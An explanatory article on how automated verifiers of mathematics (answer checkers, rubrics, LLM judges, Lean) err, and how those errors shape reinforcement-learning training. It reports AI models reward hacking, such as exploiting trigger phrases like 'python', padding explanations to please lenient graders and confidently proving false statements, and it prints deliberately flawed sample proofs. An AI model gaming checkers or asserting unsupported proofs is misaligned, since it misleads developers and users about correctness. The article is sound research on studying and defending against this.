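# How proof checkers, rubric graders and LLM judges fail against fluent but wrong mathematics

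## What a verifier checks, and the two ways it can be wrong

A verifier is a program or model that gives a piece of mathematical work a verdict or a score. Developers use verifiers to test and train large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual training loop. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average and makes the policy more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above it. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to read the attempts.

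Human marking is more dependable, but it is slow. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for high-school students. Four graders with olympiad backgrounds marked the 264 solutions, with two graders reading each one. Research-level work takes even more people. For the benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. A training run that samples eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems produces 80,000 solutions. No panel of mathematicians can mark those quickly enough for training to continue, so developers use software instead. The software rejects some correct solutions and accepts some wrong ones, including some that read like sound proofs.

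### Five kinds of verifier

A final-answer checker compares the last number or expression in a solution with an answer key and ignores the reasoning. Executable tests run code to try a program on sample inputs or to check a formula or construction numerically. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say whether a solution is correct or to score it.

A rubric lists criteria and the points each is worth. A person or an LLM awards points for each criterion and adds them up. Petrov and colleagues' rubric for the olympiad's first problem, a question about the digits of a large power, gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting that formula, two for bounding it and one for finishing the argument. A formal proof checker works on a proof written in code. The best known is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer can check every step, but it certifies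 only the theorem as stated in the code.

Gupta and Joshi group Lean with executable tests because both run what the model submits. Distinguishing them matters in mathematics because a test covers only the cases someone thought to try, while a Lean proof can cover infinitely many numbers.

The form of the question limits the choice of verifier. The evaluation platform MathArena uses answer extraction for contests with numerical answers, Lean for 41 theorems from recent research papers, and human experts together with a jury of LLMs for the 2026 USA olympiad (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Few open problems come with a test that a program can run. Most, as *FrontierMath Erdős* points out, ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no single object for a program to inspect.

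### A false claim about primes

The polynomial n² + n + 41, a close relative of one that Leonhard Euler published, gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41² and so not prime. Here is a flawed proof that it gives a prime for every whole number n.

> Write f(n) = n² + n + 41. Direct computation shows that f(0), f(1), …, f(39) are all prime, and none is smaller than 41. Now let p be a prime below 41. Since f(n + p) − f(n) = p(2n + p + 1), whether p divides f(n) depends only on the remainder that n leaves on division by p. Each possible remainder lies between 0 and 39, and there f takes prime values larger than p, so p never divides f(n). Hence no value of f has a prime factor below 41. It follows by the standard sieve argument that f(n) is prime for every n. ∎

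Everything before the last sentence is true. The invalid step is the appeal to the sieve argument. A composite number N must have a prime factor no larger than √N, so having no prime factors below 41 guarantees that N is prime only if N is less than 41². The values of f stay below that bound up to n = 39, where f(n) is 1601, but f(40) equals 41².

The same fact can be posed as a short-answer question: what is the smallest whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime? The answer key lists 40. A solver who notices only that 41 divides every term when n = 41 will answer 41, which is a counterexample but not the smallest.

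### Why wrong mathematics reads well

The proof above is fluent but wrong. It reads like a sound proof because it defines its notation, checks some cases, proves a small lemma correctly and connects its lines with "since", "hence" and "it follows". But one of its steps is invalid, and at the one place where the argument needs work, it says only "standard". A proof can also be fluent but wrong by missing a case or by solving a different problem without saying so.

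Language models write this way at research level too. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research. AI systems gave confident proofs for all ten, and the organizers found that two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Results improved in the second round, where the best system got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

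Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, wrote for three of the first-round problems. All eight relied on at least one important claim that the model neither proved nor cited, a fault they call premise smuggling. The answer to one problem depends on whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, which they are not. The model asserted a false equivalence, labelled it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The audit confirmed no invented citations, so a verifier that only looked up references would have found little wrong.

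Stock phrases mark some of these steps. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a detector that searches a proof for wording such as "well-known" or "standard argument", then asks an LLM whether the proof relies on the claim without justifying it. All five claims it confirmed were real faults. It missed the faults in four of the eight proofs, where the model had applied a real theorem or formula outside the conditions where it holds and used no stock phrase. The sieve argument in the running example has the same defect, and deleting the word "standard" would make it harder to spot. The 50% miss rate is only a rough indication, because eight proofs are a very small sample and the researchers relied on their own reading to decide what counted as a fault.

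Other error counts show a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), unsupported inference was the most common error among models working without outside help. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, dismissed essential steps as "trivial", and that several models claimed patterns they had seen in small cases held in general. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) also reports induction proofs that state the hypothesis but never show how one case leads to the next, and arguments that assume their conclusion.

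Some faults are subtler, and a reader who checks a proof line by line may miss them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a First Proof attempt that solved a known problem about similar-looking polynomials instead of the one posed, and another in which each local step was correct but nothing showed that the pieces fit together.

People who cannot solve a problem usually know it, but the models in the 2025 olympiad test almost always claimed success. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested for this directly by altering competition problems until they were false but plausible, much like the claim about primes, and asking models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, gave a supposed proof of the false statement 29% of the time. On the proof-style problems, it did so 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time when it could not.

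More skilled models claim to prove false statements less often, but they still do it. In the MathArena results of May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA olympiad but claimed to prove about 28% of a set of false statements adapted from research papers. The next-best model claimed to prove more than 60% of them.

### False positives, false negatives and the reference grader

A false positive is wrong work that the verifier accepts, as when a judge passes the proof about primes. A false negative is correct work that the verifier rejects, as when a final-answer checker rejects "0.5" because its key has "1/2". The false positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects.

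Verifiers differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements by Cai and colleagues, who compared two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted none of the wrong ones. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi caution against generalizing this to all rule-based or LLM verifiers, since which error a checker tends to make depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that check mathematical constructions can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026, benchmark organizers withdrew two open problems because their checking programs did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

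Both definitions depend on what "correct" means, which is partly a choice. A solution that reaches 40 by bad reasoning is correct if the developer cares only about the answer, but accepting it is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning.

Verifying proofs is also difficult because some errors can be repaired. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran their verification system on eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision. A verifier that rejected all eleven would have been right about the texts as written but misleading about the theorems. Nie and colleagues therefore have their system classify each alleged error as not real, minor or substantial, and reject a proof only if it contains a substantial error.

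To count a verifier's mistakes, researchers need a reference grader, a stronger or independent human or model whose verdict is treated as correct. In the 2025 olympiad test, the human graders were the reference when Petrov and colleagues had LLMs grade the same solutions. The humans gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini, given the rubric and a verified solution, gave them an average of 19.5.

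An LLM can serve as the reference for a narrower task if someone checks it first. *BrokenMath* labelled 250 responses by hand and chose a panel of three LLM calls that agreed with those labels 95% of the time. The panel was given the original theorem and only had to decide whether a response had accepted the altered one, which is much easier than finding the flaw in an unfamiliar proof.

### How the share of correct attempts changes what "accepted" means

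Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how many of the attempts were correct to begin with. It is about 90% only if half of them were. The numbers for 1,000 attempts are as follows.

| Correct attempts | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted pile that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 10% |
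| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | about 92% |

The judge is the same in every row. It accepts nearly all correct attempts and a tenth of wrong ones, so when correct attempts are rare enough, most of the attempts it accepts are wrong. In training, every accepted attempt earns the reward.

Nie and colleagues express the same relation as a cost, namely the number of accepted solutions that an expert must read for each correct one among them:

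1 + (1 − p) × a / (p × (1 − b))

Here p is the share of attempts that are correct, a is the false positive rate and b is the false negative rate. The judge in the table accepts 2 attempts for each correct one it accepts when p is 10%, and 12 when p is 1%. To get back to 2 at p = 1%, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%. Accuracy is a poor guide when so few attempts are correct, because at p = 1% a verifier that rejects everything is 99% accurate even though it accepts no correct attempts.

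Shares that low do occur. In the 2025 olympiad test, the seven weakest models produced 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. If the judge in the table graded those 168, we would expect about 95% of the solutions it accepted to be wrong. For a model that gets 98% of its proofs right, the figure would be about 0.2%. So a verifier that does well on problems the models have mastered may do badly on the next, harder set, even if its error rates don't change.

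A verifier's error rates may change with the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model, but only 17% when stronger models wrote the solutions. The table holds the false positive rate at 10% throughout, which is probably too low for a fixed judge grading increasingly strong models.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes running an AI system on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Experts could not have read 700 responses, so a verifier inside the system, working in ordinary language, narrowed them to 212. Human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and they found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question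 Erdős had meant to ask. These figures don't show how many correct solutions the verifier discarded among the other 488 problems.

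## How a verifier's mistakes change what a model learns

When a verifier accepts wrong work, the model's score is too high. If developers use that verifier for training, the model also becomes more likely to write the kind of wrong work that passed. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

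### One training step

The training loop described earlier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it often uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average by calculating an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation come from the rewards in that group. The sign of the advantage determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

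Suppose the policy writes eight proofs of a theorem. One is correct, one is fluent but wrong, and six are plainly wrong. If the verifier accepts only the correct proof and the fluent one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted proof gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected proof gets −0.58.

| Proof | Advantage if the verifier makes no mistake | Advantage if it accepts the fluent proof |
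|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| Fluent but wrong | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| Each of the other six | −0.38 | −0.58 |

The formula uses only the rewards, so the wrong proof gets as much reinforcement as the correct one. The correct proof also loses about a third of the advantage it would have had. On a harder problem, all eight proofs may be wrong. If the verifier accepts one of them, that proof gets the full +2.65, and no correct proof is reinforced. If the verifier accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

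### Random errors mostly slow learning

One bad group does little harm if the verifier's errors fall at random, because training averages over thousands of groups. Let a and b again be the false positive and false negative rates. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong attempt earns an average of a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong work equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong work more often. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages by the same amount, so the gap between them is still J. Dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the gap in advantage J/σ. In the MATH-500 measurements given earlier, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the LLM verifier.

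We can use J to explain how a policy can improve even when most of the work it gets rewarded for is wrong. The judge with 10% error rates accepted 9 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so the mean reward was 0.108. A correct proof earns 0.9 on average, far above the mean, while a wrong proof earns 0.1, slightly below it. Training makes the 99 accepted wrong proofs more likely and the 891 rejected ones less likely. If nothing distinguishes the 99 from the 891, these two effects nearly cancel, and training on balance makes correct proofs more likely.

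Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into an equation for w, the share of a policy's attempts that are wrong:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong attempts eventually disappear if J is positive, eventually dominate if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. Noise that leaves J positive changes the speed of learning but not the final result. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

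The result assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is correct. It also assumes that the policy sometimes solves the problem, because training cannot reinforce a correct attempt that never appears. The basic equation describes small, smooth updates based on averages, whereas real training uses small groups of attempts. It also leaves out a common penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of correct and wrong attempts that depends on J, so random errors can lower its final accuracy as well as slow its training.

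They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They flipped the test results at random to produce different values of J. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training and 20.8% after training with no flips. It reached 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0, and fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1. These results confirm the direction of learning, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show that the noisy runs would eventually have matched the run with no flips.

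The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives but only 14.6% when they were all false positives. The division by σ in the equation may explain the difference. Accepting most of the wrong attempts makes the rewards vary more, which raises σ and shrinks the signal. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is about 1.6 with the false negatives and 0.7 with the false positives.

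### How much noise a model tolerates, and why the evidence is narrow

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test by reversing every reward on a random 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. J was therefore 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes J zero, training failed. The experiment doesn't directly test GRPO because it used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average.

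Other models tolerate less. Gupta and Joshi note that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were reversed. J is still 0.4 at that rate, which should only have slowed learning.

A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why Qwen did so well. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its solutions grew too long to finish. They infer that the model had learned most of the necessary reasoning before this training began, and that the rewards mostly brought it out. If they are right, a high score after training is weak evidence that the rewards were good.

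The model may also have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the gains from noisy and even random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad rewards could therefore come from having memorized the benchmark.

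This matters for the whole literature because, of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. The trained models are also small by current standards, rarely exceeding 32 billion parameters. It isn't safe to assume that a frontier model learning to write research proofs would tolerate the same 40%.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Now suppose that the 99 wrong proofs the judge accepted all contain the same phrase and the 891 it rejected do not. The two effects no longer cancel. Training reinforces the phrase, so more attempts contain it and the false positive rate rises from 10%. This error is exploitable, and it can't be detected from the value of J before training.

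In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and exploitable errors by starting with an exact checker and adding one fault at a time. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated fresh problems throughout, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the test problems right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

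| Fault added to the checker | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

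Models rewarded for using the word "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number. The checker kept rewarding this, and the models lost the ability they had started with.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that attempts containing a trigger would have received from an exact checker. If it is positive, attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, and rewarding the trigger usually stalls progress because the model soon earns full marks whether or not it is right. If it is negative, those attempts tend to be worse, and rewarding the trigger can destroy performance if it is also common at the start.

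Two phrases that OLMo sometimes used show how much the starting frequency matters. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of attempts at the start and became rarer during training, and accuracy reached 89%. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, and when the checker rewarded it, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over and accuracy fell to 2%. Another small Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so it never received the reward for using the word.

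A trigger's effect also depends on how often it earns the reward. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with an exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional advantage depends on an exact checker's verdicts, not on how often the trigger earns the reward. Perhaps the models had less to gain from the trigger as their accuracy rose, because a correct answer always earned the reward.

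A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. The checker that accepted nearly correct answers allowed a margin on both sides of the true value. Egashira and colleagues then allowed the margin on one side only. The new checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the rewards pushed the model's answers consistently too high or consistently too low.

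Exploitable false negatives did much less damage. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models then improved, but later than usual. A model can avoid whatever causes a false negative and still answer correctly, but once a false positive earns the full reward, training no longer favors correct answers.

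These experiments used artificial faults on easy arithmetic. The results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but a real verifier has many faults at once, and nobody knows them in advance. Some LLM judges do have real triggers, accepting a response because of its wording even when it contains no solution.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on a faulty verifier turns into reward hacking. They divide accepted attempts into correct ones and hacked ones, their name for false positives. Let s be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are hacked. The share of all attempts that are accepted and correct is then s(1 − q). Training raises s, because s is the average reward, but the reward doesn't measure q.

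Reward hacking occurs when s rises while correctness falls. Moya and colleagues show that this happens when, at some moment in training,

s × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of s)

The left side is the correct work lost as hacks make up a larger share of accepted work, and the right side is the correct work gained as the verifier accepts more attempts. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 52% while the share of accepted attempts that are hacks rises from 20% to 24%. The loss is about 2 percentage points and the gain about 1.6, so correct work falls from 40% of attempts to 39.5%. A developer watching the average reward would see only the rise from 50% to 52%.

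Two forces determine whether the hacked share grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, arises because hacks earn reward and so push the policy towards more hacks. This effect strengthens as hacks become more common. The second is leakage, which occurs when whatever makes correct work more likely than rejected work also makes hacks more likely than correct work. For example, a policy might learn to write tidier proofs because tidy proofs pass more often. If tidiness helps its wrong proofs more than its correct ones, the hacked share will grow. Leakage can also favour correct work, and if it outweighs hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

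In a small simulation, the outcome depended on what share of accepted work was hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. Correctness may therefore decline later even if an early check finds it improving.

The analysis assumes a verifier that never changes and never rejects correct work, and it replaces noisy updates with exact, continuous ones. Moya and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. The setup made hacking easy because each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and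 the researchers had already trained the model on examples that included hacks. The experiment shows that reward and correctness can differ widely, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

Developers cannot tell from training records alone whether some of the work a verifier accepted was wrong. With the same verifier, training would produce identical attempts, verdicts and updates whether all the accepted work was correct or some of it was wrong. Someone has to check accepted work by other means. When Moya and colleagues supplied the true verdicts on a random quarter of accepted responses and used them to correct the updates, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness.

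### Verifiers that score too generously

A verifier that gives scores instead of a yes or no can be optimistic, meaning that its scores are on average higher than the work deserves. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. The model's task, which was not mathematical, was to name the features of a request that led a computer access policy to allow or block it. A program could list every minimal set of features that settled each decision, so they could grade the reasons as well as the verdict.

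One optimistic verifier checked that the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. By the end of training, the verifier gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905. A proof verifier that checks for the required steps but ignores false statements around them would have a similar weakness.

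A verifier that checked only the final decision failed in a different way. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps, every attempt in a group earned the same reward, the advantages were zero, and the model learned nothing.

The most useful measurement was what Arunkumar and colleagues call selection error, the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. Selection error matters because the group average cancels any bonus or penalty that applies equally to every attempt. An LLM judge that was slightly too strict but ranked explanations well did no measurable harm. Random mistakes in reading the cited features disturbed the rankings and did a lot of harm, leaving the true score at 0.678 in one run with a 15% error rate per feature. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, optimistic verifiers did about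 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the padding-prone verifier ten times, using different software and another model. The verifier lowered the true score relative to a correctly trained model every time, clearly in seven cases. The loss was smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and the researchers could not find out why.

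### A better model makes errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's error rate can rise even if the policy never learns a trigger. In the result mentioned earlier, from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. It therefore accepted 83% of the strong model's wrong solutions. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J could be no higher than 0.68 for the weak model and 0.17 for the strong one.

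Zhou and colleagues read examples to find out why. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other easily visible mistakes. The stronger models might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a solution that was coherent but wrong. A separate LLM check of many solutions found the same pattern, with fewer easily visible mistakes as the models improved.

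On harder problems, verifiers made a different kind of mistake. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct work when their own answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier's own answer was wrong in 39.1% of the false negatives on their hard problems. Training that moves on to harder problems as the model improves may therefore involve more verifier errors of both kinds.

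That remains an inference. Zhou and colleagues compared finished solutions from different models rather than following one model through training. They also counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key, so they missed flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Gupta and Joshi found a more direct sign in a model for scoring individual reasoning steps, which became less accurate as training went on. Training a policy against a judge of whole proofs, as the AI company MiniMax has done, is a closer test. Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker to follow the error rate throughout their arithmetic experiments. The checker that tolerated nearly correct answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

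## Final-answer checkers: right answers from wrong reasoning

A final-answer checker extracts the answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the answer key. By convention, developers tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker reads the last box. The checker in *ReSI-Math* (2026), a recent training method, can read multiple-choice options, integers, decimals, fractions, radicals, coordinates and symbolic expressions.

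The second step, normalization, removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. The comparison can then be strict or lenient. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes a checker that tries three comparisons in turn. It checks for identical strings, then for numbers that differ by no more than 0.01%, and then uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to test whether the expressions are equal. "1/2" and "0.5" fail the first comparison but pass the second. (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 need the third.

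The short-answer question about primes asks for the smallest whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. The answer key is 40. The following response earns full reward.

> The constant term is 41. A polynomial of the form n² + n + c always gives its first non-prime value at n = c − 1. The answer is therefore 40.

The rule in the middle is false. For c = 7, the rule puts the first non-prime value at n = 6, but n = 1 already gives 9. Since n² + n + c equals c² at n = c − 1, a non-prime value must appear by then, but the response doesn't rule out an earlier one. The checker reads only "40" and gives a reward of 1. A solver who tests all the values correctly but miscopies the answer as 41 gets 0.

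### How often a right answer hides a bad argument

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 146 competition problems with definite answers. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review.

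| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) |

So about half of the right answers came with unsound reasoning. One unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, so some of the failures may have been easy to repair. But 34.1% of the faults the annotators recorded were guesses, which usually contain no argument to repair.

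*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, which found even worse results on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o3-mini reached the right answer, its full solution was correct 14.3% of the time. The figure was zero for DeepSeek-R1 and two other models.

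Those models are old now. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of LLM judges looked for solutions that replaced the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically. The share of correct final answers reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, included as a weak reference, and was 21.0% for GPT-5.5.

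These figures measure something slightly different from Guo and colleagues' figures. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. Some of the "shortcuts" may therefore be valid methods that the problem's author didn't want.

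Ren and colleagues also describe their rates as lower bounds, because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had marked. But the judges flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. With those error rates, they would overstate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. They flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so false alarms must be rarer there, but the figures for the stronger models could be either too high or too low.

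In a second, more persuasive experiment, Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. A little over half of the lost score had therefore come from shortcuts. The rest had come from solutions without shortcuts that the models no longer attempted or no longer got right.

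Many flaws in solutions with right answers are also small. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of LLMs examined one model's solutions to the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Solutions with the right answer averaged 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered only 0.17 fatal. Solutions with the wrong answer averaged 2.31 fatal defects. A right answer is therefore evidence of sound reasoning, though weaker evidence on hard problems than on easy ones.

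### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, asked how a model gets the right answer when its reasoning fails. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, rewarding only its final answers. Four annotators then studied its solutions to problems from four benchmarks. They started from categories suggested by an automated analysis and settled on six kinds of fault.

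| Fault in a solution with the right answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the result for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after confused or invalid steps | 21 |
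| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A miracle step is a jump to the correct result that nothing earlier in the solution supports. One problem asked for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. After checking the case n = 1, it stated that there were no other solutions.

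To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Across the four benchmarks, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time, so the model clearly had some way of reaching answers without working them out.

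Mang and colleagues, who propose rubric-based rewards to fix this problem, suspect that the model had memorized answers from its original training data. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. The model might also be good at estimating roughly what an answer should be, and the probe can't fully separate the two explanations. The distinction matters little for training, because the reward is the same either way.

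They also compared two ways of counting solved problems. The standard pass rate counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right final answer. The verified pass rate also requires that attempt's reasoning to be sound, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts agreed well with human annotations. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the standard rate was about 58% and the verified rate was 26.7%.

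With so many attempts, a model can easily reach the right answer by luck. A program that guessed a random integer from 0 to 999 each time would be right at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of problems, which is better than the model's standard rate. The gap is therefore a good reason to distrust standard pass rates when N is large, but it doesn't measure how often a single right answer comes from unsound reasoning.

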